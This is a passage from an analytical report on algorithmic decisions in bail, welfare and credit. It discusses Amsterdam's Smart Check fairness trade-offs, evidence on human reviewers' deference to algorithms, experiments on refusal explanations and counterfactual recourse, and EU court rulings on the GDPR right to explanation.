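The two bail studies may conflict because they tested different things. The New York researchers built a model for the purpose from a huge local dataset, while the trial evaluated an existing risk assessment tool. The language model is also from an earlier generation than those now in use. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Which judge hears a case may matter more to the defendant than whether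 that judge sees a score.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

The bail researchers either studied tools that courts already used or ran simulations. Amsterdam tried to build a fair system from the start. It also measured how its own staff performed, which few public bodies do.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to investigate the application. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. In more than half of cases, they find nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over this screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

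Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see which features raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

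The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |

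The third row is the first multiplied by the second. The model was less fair to Dutch applicants on the second row's measure, because a flag against them was more often mistaken, but less fair to non-Dutch applicants on the third, because a larger share of them faced a needless investigation. The city chose the third measure, reasoning that the harm comes from being investigated without cause. If the two groups differed in the share of applications that needed investigating, equal figures in all three rows would still have left a gap on a fourth measure, the share of applicants wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation.

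To correct the imbalance, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to those who had deserved investigation and more weight to those who had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. Its bias had also reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

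The extra flags probably arose because more than half of the applications in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the model's cut-off too low for the real population, which it could easily have corrected. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

The difference between women and men may partly have been chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men from equal numbers of applicants, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women, but a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. This would fit the account on openresearch.amsterdam, a site linked to the city, which describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. Unlike the journalists' account, it also says the model seemed to work better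 than the old method, with fewer false positives.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts of the pilot conflict. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, found that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody knows how caseworkers would have judged those 1,600 applications.

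In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. It went back to using caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, made a version of the double-standard argument when he objected that going back to caseworkers also meant choosing a biased procedure.

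The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had opposed the model from the beginning. It argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its members also thought the existing procedure was discriminatory, so they would not have seen caseworkers as a fair alternative to a biased model. Applicants might have gained more from fewer investigations than from a better way of choosing whom to investigate.

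### What oversight rules assume about reviewers

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked each of the model's flags, another investigated and a third made the final decision. Staff also received training on the danger of trusting the model too much. Many laws require similar human oversight, which is meant to catch the machine's mistakes.

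Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that little evidence supports this hope. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

An agency can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output without looking. Giving officials discretion to overrule outputs helps only if they can tell which ones are wrong, and Green cites many studies in which people could not. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions instead trusted the algorithm too little, often overruling recommendations to release defendants.

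Rules on meaningful human involvement require reviewers to understand the system and weigh its advice against everything else they know. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. In others, training and explicit instructions to check the system did not stop people from deferring to it.

An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its errors. Green considers this task harder than making the prediction themselves. His argument is strongest when the reviewer sees only what the algorithm saw, and weaker when the reviewer can also telephone the applicant or read a doctor's letter.

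Green also objects to how blame is assigned when an algorithm fails. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had made a mistake, but they had not chosen to buy the system. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval.

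He acknowledges a counterexample in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overruled many of a screening tool's errors. His proposal also leaves the existing human procedure in place while the agency gathers evidence, and that procedure may be biased too, as Amsterdam found.

Even a fairly careful reviewer can make results worse. Suppose a system produces *N* outputs, of which *E* are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrules a share *o* of the right ones. Then

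errors after review = *E* × (1 − *c*) + (*N* − *E*) × *o*

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors (*c*) but wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs (*o*). That leaves 60 of the original errors and adds 45 new ones, for a total of 105, five more than without any review. The reviewer did much better than chance, but there were nine times as many correct outputs as errors. The more accurate a system is, the more selective its reviewers have to be to reduce the total number of errors.

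### How often reviewers defer

Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed the advice just as often whether or not the AI was programmed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The fair AI reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced their decisions. An applicant would therefore gain more from a fair system than from a person checking an unfair one.

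*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the rate of following incorrect advice from an AI system was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. These rates exclude cases where someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when an official approves a flawed application.

Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong places. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. For decisions with no single right answer, the paper proposes testing whether a different score would change the reviewer's decision about the same applicant. If equally accurate models score an applicant differently and the reviewer follows whichever score is shown,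 the review has not protected the applicant from an arbitrary choice of model.

The way people use a tool can also change over time, so a short experiment can miss later effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions when a risk tool was introduced and then drifted back toward their earlier habits.

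Much of this research is far removed from daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that the field consists largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A participant who wrongly rejects an invented applicant does not have to face a real person or work under a manager who counts cases.

### The parole experiment

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole. The researchers took criminal histories from real Florida records and reassigned them so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was.

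| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude from the third row, and from similar results for sex and for other measures, that the charts made people fairer. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as alone, and a single mistake can produce a gap of 25 points when someone judges only four Black and four white candidates. The last row gives the average gap for completely unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, and it falls almost exactly as the measured gap does. The researchers concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers of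 decisions would not distort their results, but the last row suggests that those unequal numbers could explain the whole improvement in the third row.

The experiment also cannot show whether good advice helps, because the simulated recommendations were right exactly half the time and following them could not improve accuracy. Anyone who ignored them would have agreed with half of them by chance. Participants agreed with 58.9%, about what we would expect if they followed the advice blindly in 18% of cases and ignored it in the rest. With the chart, agreement was 56.6%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The participants were not parole officers, and their answers did not affect whether any prisoner was released.

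### When review changes the outcome

Of the conditions for useful review, the reviewer's access to additional information has the best support. The judges who improved on the algorithm seem to have used relevant facts that it lacked. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others, in which AI predictions did not, on average, help radiologists decide correctly unless they had contextual information. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing, but talking to the affected person gives them more.

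Experiments cited by Green found that people also made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. If they see the suggestion first, it may shape how they read the file. The experiments did not test whether reviewers' financial independence from the deployer helps, though it is reasonable to want that too, given the incentives in the disputes over benefits and medical care.

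Reviewers cannot correct an output without the authority to change it, but the bail judges had full authority and most of them used it badly. Formal authority can also be hard to use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit claims. A staff member at a civil society organisation pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time, and may have to write a report if they disagree with the tool, but not if they agree. The report must justify the disagreement, and quality assurance staff then check it. The study identifies this as a risk but does not measure its effect.

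Making it harder to disagree with the algorithm may deter bad overrides as well as good ones. The report might even protect a claimant whose caseworker resembles the weaker bail judges. A deployer that wants to encourage only good overrides could require a short reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that neither is easier.

There is less direct evidence about the effect of time, because none of these studies varied how long reviewers had while keeping everything else the same. Presumably nobody can check a long file in two minutes. More time would probably help reviewers who can find out something further, such as why a payment was missed, but do little for those who have only the score to look at.

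*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Suppose a deployer sends reviewers only the outputs its system marks as uncertain, and these include 30 of the system's 100 mistakes. If the reviewers correct 40% of the mistakes they see, they will correct 12. The other 70 mistakes never reach them, so those will stand however good the reviewers are.

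The deployer can also decide whether reviewers may reverse refusals, approvals or both. If they see only refusals, and can only confirm or reverse them, their mistakes cannot take away anything an applicant would otherwise have received. Many of the 45 spoiled outputs in the calculation above might be approvals turned into refusals, which this arrangement would prevent. The deployer would have to pay for benefits or loans granted in error, which may be why it would rather let reviewers reverse approvals too.

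Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every decision-maker, because skilled reviewers improve on the algorithm while most would do better to follow it. The judges who improved on it did not differ from the others in experience or political affiliation, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A deployer therefore cannot pick good reviewers from their CVs alone, and has to record each reviewer's overrides and check later, where possible, whether they were correct.

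## Experiments on whether explanations help the people affected

People usually appeal a decision only when they suspect a mistake, and the explanation in the decision letter may be the only information they have. Researchers have run experiments on whether explanations help people notice a wrong decision, and whether they help people who accept a refusal and apply again.

### Spotting a wrong refusal

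The largest of these experiments comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit card applications. For each one, participants imagined being the applicant, read a profile that they were to treat as true, and then read the lender's decision and explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know", and they earned money for each correct judgement. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes.

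The algorithm was a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The researchers built it from the FCA's credit records to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. One of the five applications was a correct acceptance and one a correct refusal. The other three were wrong refusals:

- **Wrong data:** the applicant's profile showed no debt collection accounts, but the lender's message listed one.
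- **Overreliance on one fact:** the applicant earned £180,000 a year and was using 11% of their credit limit, but the algorithm rejected them solely because of one debt collection account.
- **A relevant fact left out:** the applicant earned £280,000 a year, but the algorithm did not use income.

Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random. The "data list" showed six facts about the applicant, the source of each, and the average for past applicants. The "factor list" showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. A third version added the sources and averages to the factor list. The fourth also stated the exact rule. For the applicant earning £180,000, the rule was to reject anyone with a debt collection account in the past 24 months.

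The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly when given the data list, and how many percentage points higher or lower that figure was with the other explanations. Every difference of two points or more is statistically significant.

| Decision | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
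| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant fact left out | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The last two groups differed only in whether they saw the rule. Seeing it made people 12 points less likely to catch the overreliance, 5 points less likely to catch the missing fact and 2 points less likely to catch the wrong data.

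The bottom row understates how much this could matter to someone wrongly refused, because it includes the two correct decisions, which nearly everyone judged correctly. On the three wrong refusals alone, people with the data list were right 73% of the time, and people who saw the rule were right about 61% of the time.

The overall ranking also depends on which mistakes the researchers chose to include. The factor list was slightly better than the data list at exposing wrong data. On these figures, it would have ranked higher if wrong data had caused more than about four in five wrong refusals, with the rest split evenly between the other two faults. The experiment does not show how often each fault causes wrong refusals at real lenders.

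Wrong data was also the only fault that participants could check against the profile. In the other two cases, "wrong" meant that the decision differed from the researchers' prediction of who would miss a payment. The applicant earning £280,000 had a late payment on record and was using 80% of their credit limit, so a participant who accepted that refusal may have judged the risk reasonably.

People with the data list might have been more willing to challenge any refusal. They accepted the correct refusal as often as the others did, which counts against this explanation. But the applicant in that case was worse than average on all six facts, so few people would have challenged the decision with or without the list. A correct refusal of someone with a mixed record would have been a better test.

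### Why seeing the rule may have made people accept it

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. They formed these after seeing the results since, according to the FCA's short web summary *Credit where credit is due*, they had not anticipated how the effects would vary with the type of error.

One hypothesis is that a mistake is easier to see when there is less to read. In the wrong-data case, the factor list had only one line, about a debt collection account the applicant knew did not exist. In the data list, that line was one of six. The advantage might disappear with an algorithm that uses dozens of facts.

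The other hypothesis is that people who learn how the algorithm works start checking whether the lender followed its rule and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. Someone who reads that one debt collection account means rejection, and sees one on file, can confirm that the lender was consistent but may never ask whether that is a good reason to reject a person with an income of £180,000. The harm done by adding the rule fits this hypothesis well.

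The other explanations may also have done worse than the data list partly because of what they left out. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reprints the messages, and only the data list mentioned income, putting the applicant's £180,000 next to an average of £43,166. The other messages omitted income because the algorithm had not used it, so participants who saw them could find it only in the profile. The data list also warned that the algorithm did not always consider everything shown, which was close to a hint when the algorithm's error was to leave out a fact. The omissions cannot explain the effect of adding the rule, since both groups in that comparison saw the same facts. A message that listed all six facts and marked the ones the algorithm had used might combine the advantages of both lists, but the researchers did not test one.

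People who saw more of the algorithm's workings also felt more confident and better informed. With the data list, 72% said they would be confident about disagreeing with a decision, and 62% said they had enough information. With the other explanations, the first figure was 4 to 6 points higher and the second 12 to 16 points higher. The hypothesis about rule-checking could explain why confidence rose as judgement got worse. Comparing a file with a rule has a clear answer, unlike weighing a high income against an old debt, so people finish the comparison feeling that they have understood the decision.

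The question's wording makes the contrast a little less surprising. It asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing "if you thought it was wrong", and someone can be ready to object to a wrong decision but still fail to recognise one. But a lender that chose its letters by asking customers whether they had enough information would pick the version with the rule, which led people to miss more wrong refusals than any other version.

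### Reapplying after a refusal

Someone who accepts a refusal needs recourse instead, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes as a way to change a future decision. Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to generate counterfactual explanations for this purpose, but have seldom tested whether these help people more than a simple list of reasons does.

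*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants played career advisers to students who had been turned down for an internship. Each student's CV showed four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. The adviser saw feedback from the hiring manager and a timetable for the next three semesters, and could choose up to four courses, each of which added one star. The plan had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent and risked eviction. Advisers earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and 1 cent for one that took three.

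The model that accepted or rejected students used only the stars. It had no data on the timetable or the rent, just as a lender's model may have no data on an applicant's childcare. Each star added 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2 points to a student's score, depending on which of the four skills it was for.

Suppose those skills are statistics, calculus, geometry and algebra, in that order, and a student needs 2.1 more points. The adviser might learn from a counterfactual that the student would have got in with two more stars in statistics and one more in calculus (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1). The reason codes in this experiment would instead rank statistics, calculus and geometry as the three most important skills.

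If statistics courses run only in the second and third semesters, the counterfactual plan takes three semesters. But one course in statistics, two in calculus and one in geometry would also add 2.1 points, and the student could finish them in two semesters if calculus runs in both. An adviser with the ranking might find that plan, or might instead choose one course in each skill, which adds only 1.8 points and is not enough.

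In the experiments, seven combinations of courses would get each student accepted. A student could complete any of the seven in two semesters when the timetable suited the counterfactual, but only one of them in that time when it did not. The table shows how long the successful plans took on average. Differences of 0.03 or less could be due to chance.

| Feedback compared with reason codes | Timetable | Semesters with reason codes | Semesters with the other feedback |
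|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | Suits it | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| One counterfactual | Does not suit it | 2.47 | 2.90 |
| Bar chart of importance | Top skill available early | 2.06 | 2.09 |
| Bar chart of importance | Top skill available late | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| Two counterfactuals | Suits both | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Two counterfactuals | Suits one | 2.34 | 2.13 |
| Two counterfactuals | Suits neither | 2.36 | 2.95 |

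In the first experiment, with 100 people, the acceptance rates were 78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, a difference that could be due to chance. Upadhyay and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to get more students accepted. Counterfactuals led to slightly faster plans when the timetable suited them, but most people followed them even when it didn't. People with reason codes more often moved on to the next skill on the list if courses in the top one came too late.

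Since every successful plan took either two or three semesters, the average of 2.90 with counterfactuals means that only about 10% took two, compared with about 53% with reason codes. If acceptance rates were the same for both timetables, roughly 41% of students with an awkward timetable got in within two semesters when their adviser had reason codes, compared with 8% when the adviser had a counterfactual.

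The second experiment, with another 100 people, replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart, a form of feature attribution that shows how much each skill matters. The chart contained more information than the ranking but did not get more students accepted. Plans took slightly longer when the top skill was only available late. Some people seem to have read a long bar as an instruction. One took two astronomy courses because astronomy looked almost twice as important as the other skills.

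In the third experiment, 102 people received either reason codes or two counterfactuals side by side. Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate from 72.3% to 88.1%. People tended to choose a counterfactual that suited the timetable, and their students were then accepted sooner than with reason codes. When neither suited it, people usually followed one anyway. One adviser concluded that the student would come close to eviction whatever happened, although a two-semester plan was available.

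Offering more counterfactuals raises the chance that at least one suits the applicant. For example, if each has an independent 40% chance of suiting the applicant, the chance that at least one does is 64% with two counterfactuals and 87% with four. But each counterfactual also reveals more of the model, which deployers will want to avoid if they worry about applicants gaming it.

The results do not show that the letters American lenders send are better than counterfactuals. The reason codes in the experiment ranked the skills by their true weight, and advisers knew that more stars were always better and that each course added exactly one star. An applicant whose letter says only "length of residence" has much less information.

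Another approach is to ask people about their circumstances before suggesting anything. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), people had clear limits on how far they would change a particular feature, and rejected suggestions beyond those limits as unfeasible. The paper proposes that applicants state their limits at the start so that the software searches only within them. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites research in which ruling out changes, or setting acceptable ranges, helped people more than ranking features by priority. An adviser who could have entered "no later than the second semester" would have avoided the slow plans. A loan applicant might be less willing to tell a lender about her childcare, especially if she suspects the lender will use the information against her.

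### Single values and ranges

A counterfactual can also give a range instead of a single value. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026) with 236 people who estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI model. One group received no explanation, one received SHAP attributions, and two received counterfactuals showing what would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000. To illustrate with invented numbers, a point counterfactual might give a living area of 95 square metres, and an interval counterfactual might give 90 to 100 square metres.

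In the first task, people saw the model's prediction and then estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation. The estimated improvement was about 0.16 standard deviations with ranges, which just passed the usual test of significance, and 0.12 with single values, which just missed it (p = 0.079). The study found no significant difference between the types of explanation. Single values may therefore work about as well as ranges, and the results do not support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior.

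In the second task, people predicted the model's output for new houses, and no group did better than the others. The explanations may have helped people interpret a given prediction without teaching them how the model worked. In the third task, people chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves. Those who had received ranges chose the model more often than those with no explanation, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. Relying more on a model is an improvement only if the model is accurate enough to justify it, and the study did not vary the model's accuracy.

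The participants in this experiment were not applying for anything. A range might be more useful to a rejected applicant because it gives her more room to plan around her own circumstances, but researchers would need something like the course-planning task to test this.

### What people like, understand and achieve

In each course-planning experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the other feedback to reason codes: 74% preferred the single counterfactual, 76% the bar chart and 75% the two counterfactuals. They liked exact numbers and clear targets. Before stating a preference, they learned how many of their plans had succeeded in total, but not how many had succeeded with each kind of feedback. This gave them little chance to notice that the feedback they liked had sometimes slowed them down.

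Counterfactuals were less popular in an older study, *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021), in which 216 people, and then another 960, chose between pairs of explanations on behalf of an imagined consumer. For targeted adverts and approved loans, people preferred a list of important factors to a counterfactual. For rejected loans, they had no clear preference. The result for approved loans makes sense, since few people who have just got a loan want to know what would have led to a rejection. Participants in the later study had also used the feedback to solve a problem, and were comparing counterfactuals with a bare ranking.

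People in both studies tended to like detail. Ramon and colleagues' participants preferred explanations with six factors to those with three in almost every condition, and for loans they preferred specific facts to general categories. The FCA's participants were most likely to say they had enough information when they had seen the rule.

People often did learn from the detail. When Belton and colleagues asked which change would do most to get an applicant accepted, 67% of those with the data list answered correctly, compared with about 85% of those who had seen the factor list or the rule. But these explanations also made people less likely to object when the algorithm gave too much weight to its most important factor. Many people still did not understand the tool's role. All the messages explained that it did not make decisions on its own, but only 46% of people with the data list, and 34%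 of those who saw the rule, could pick out the correct description.

Earlier psychology experiments had already found that people can rate one kind of explanation as more helpful even when it doesn't help them more. Four experiments with 720 participants used an app that judged whether someone was over the drink-drive limit, or whether a chemical was safe to handle. The app explained its answers with either a counterfactual (an empty stomach would have put him over the limit) or a cause (he was under the limit because his stomach was full). In the first experiment, people rated the counterfactuals as more helpful than the causes but were no better at predicting the app's answers with them.

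In the second experiment, people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical, and they made better decisions overall after counterfactuals. But the advantage came from cases with a good outcome, such as being under the limit. In cases with a bad outcome, people decided better after a plain statement of the cause. A refusal is a bad outcome, so the result gives some reason to state the cause of a refusal as well as what would have reversed it. However, a decision about driving differs a lot from a loan application, and the effect varied from item to item.

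In the last two experiments, the app was always wrong, and neither kind of explanation had an advantage. People were much less likely to agree with its wrong answers about alcohol, which they knew something about, than with those about unfamiliar chemicals. Loan applicants may likewise be able to spot a false entry in their own file but not a faulty assumption about what predicts repayment.

### From an imagined refusal to a real one

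None of the participants in these experiments had lost anything. The FCA's participants imagined being refused a credit card, and the course planners could earn a few cents by preventing a fictional student's eviction. People who really need the money might read an explanation more carefully, or they might be too upset to read it carefully.

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that their negative results are still informative because real life contains even more circumstances that a system has no data on. That is a good reason to expect counterfactuals to fail some people, but the experiments don't measure how many. Real applicants also know their own lives better than an adviser knows a stranger's timetable. A parent who cannot work more shifts is more likely to give up than to blindly follow advice to earn £10,000 more. Giving up is also a failure, but another suggestion or a ranked list of factors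 might prevent it.

The models were also unusually simple and stable. One was a small decision tree and another was a formula with four weights. Neither changed between the refusal and the next application, and the explanations described both accurately. Each course reliably added one star and affected nothing else, unlike many changes a loan applicant could make. An explanation of a large learned model may be only approximately right, which would make any plan based on it riskier.

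The FCA experiment came closest to testing how people contest decisions, but its participants did so by selecting an option on a screen and a reason from a list. They knew that the algorithm could be wrong, and three of the five decisions they saw were wrong. More than 90% of them challenged the refusal based on wrong data, whereas patients in Medicare Advantage appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023. After noticing a mistake, nobody in these experiments had to gather documents, wait for an answer or persuade a lender to change its mind, as a real appeal can require.

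Advice on how to succeed next time could discourage people from appealing. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* cites a study in which people who found a recommendation reasonable were more likely to accept the automated decision.

A lender could test whether explanations help applicants by randomly varying the explanation in its real refusal letters. It would need to count how many people dispute the decision, how many disputes succeed, and how many applicants later reapply and get a loan. It would also have to re-examine a random sample of refusals for each version of the letter, including undisputed ones, because a letter that prompts more disputes may only be prompting more mistaken disputes.

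## What statutes and court rulings require

A lender that has tested several refusal letters and found the best one still has to check that it complies with the law. Legal requirements differ between countries and, in the United States, between states. In the European Union, most of them come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and covers almost any organisation that uses personal data.

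### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made "solely" by automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

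Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If it makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them. Under Articles 13 and 14, the organisation must provide this information even if nobody asks.

None of these GDPR articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles, but they create no rights of their own. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can use it to exercise their other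 rights. According to AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, scholars had by then traced the supposed right to four different articles as well as the recital.

The dispute mattered to applicants because it concerned what a lender had to tell them. If Wachter and her colleagues were right, a lender could tell everyone that it considers income, missed payments and years at the address, but their critics' reading would require it to tell the applicant with 11 points how those facts had led to her refusal.

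### When a score counts as a decision

People can use these rights only against an organisation that makes decisions about them, and in lending it is not always clear which organisation that is. SCHUFA, a German company, sells scores that predict whether people will make their payments. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

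The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held that a credit agency such as SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a third party "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Without this ruling, nobody would have owed OQ an account of her score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU wanted to avoid this gap. In OQ's case, the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

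The ruling also made the scoring itself unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if no one has objected. German legislation might have provided one, but the German court had serious doubts about it, and the CJEU left that court to decide.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. Another agency can therefore dispute the facts. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another refuses 60 and approves the other 40 after reading their bank statements. The first bank resembles those in OQ's case. It is unclear whether the second draws strongly enough on the score, because the Court set no threshold.

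An affected person seldom has such figures, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court presumed that a company that pays for an agency's scores relies heavily on them, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Three months later, in OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), an appeal court took the view that a claimant cannot get an injunction against scoring without showing a decision that rested largely on the score. The two positions are compatible because the presumption only helps people who can point to a decision, such as a company turning them down, but cannot prove the reason for it.

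Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applied a similar rule to explanations in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a low score could lead it to refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. A lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain its scoring because the score could be decisive. The higher court overturned the order because that possibility was not enough, and the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about him.

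This makes the right weakest for people who do not know what happened to them. A shopper who was never offered payment by invoice may not realise that the shop offers it to others. They can still use the general part of Article 15 to ask the agency which companies received their score, and then ask those companies what they decided, but they would have to suspect something first.

### The ten-euro phone contract

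In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of the dispute over explanation. The Austrian data protection authority had sided with the complainant, CK, and Dun & Bradstreet appealed, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. In October 2019 a court found that the company had broken the GDPR because it had told her little more than that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. The Vienna city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already done enough, although it had sent her nothing new.

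CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. She had reason to check them, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had turned her down as unable to afford €10 a month.

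The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The court reasoned that this information is meant to help people use their Article 22 right to contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

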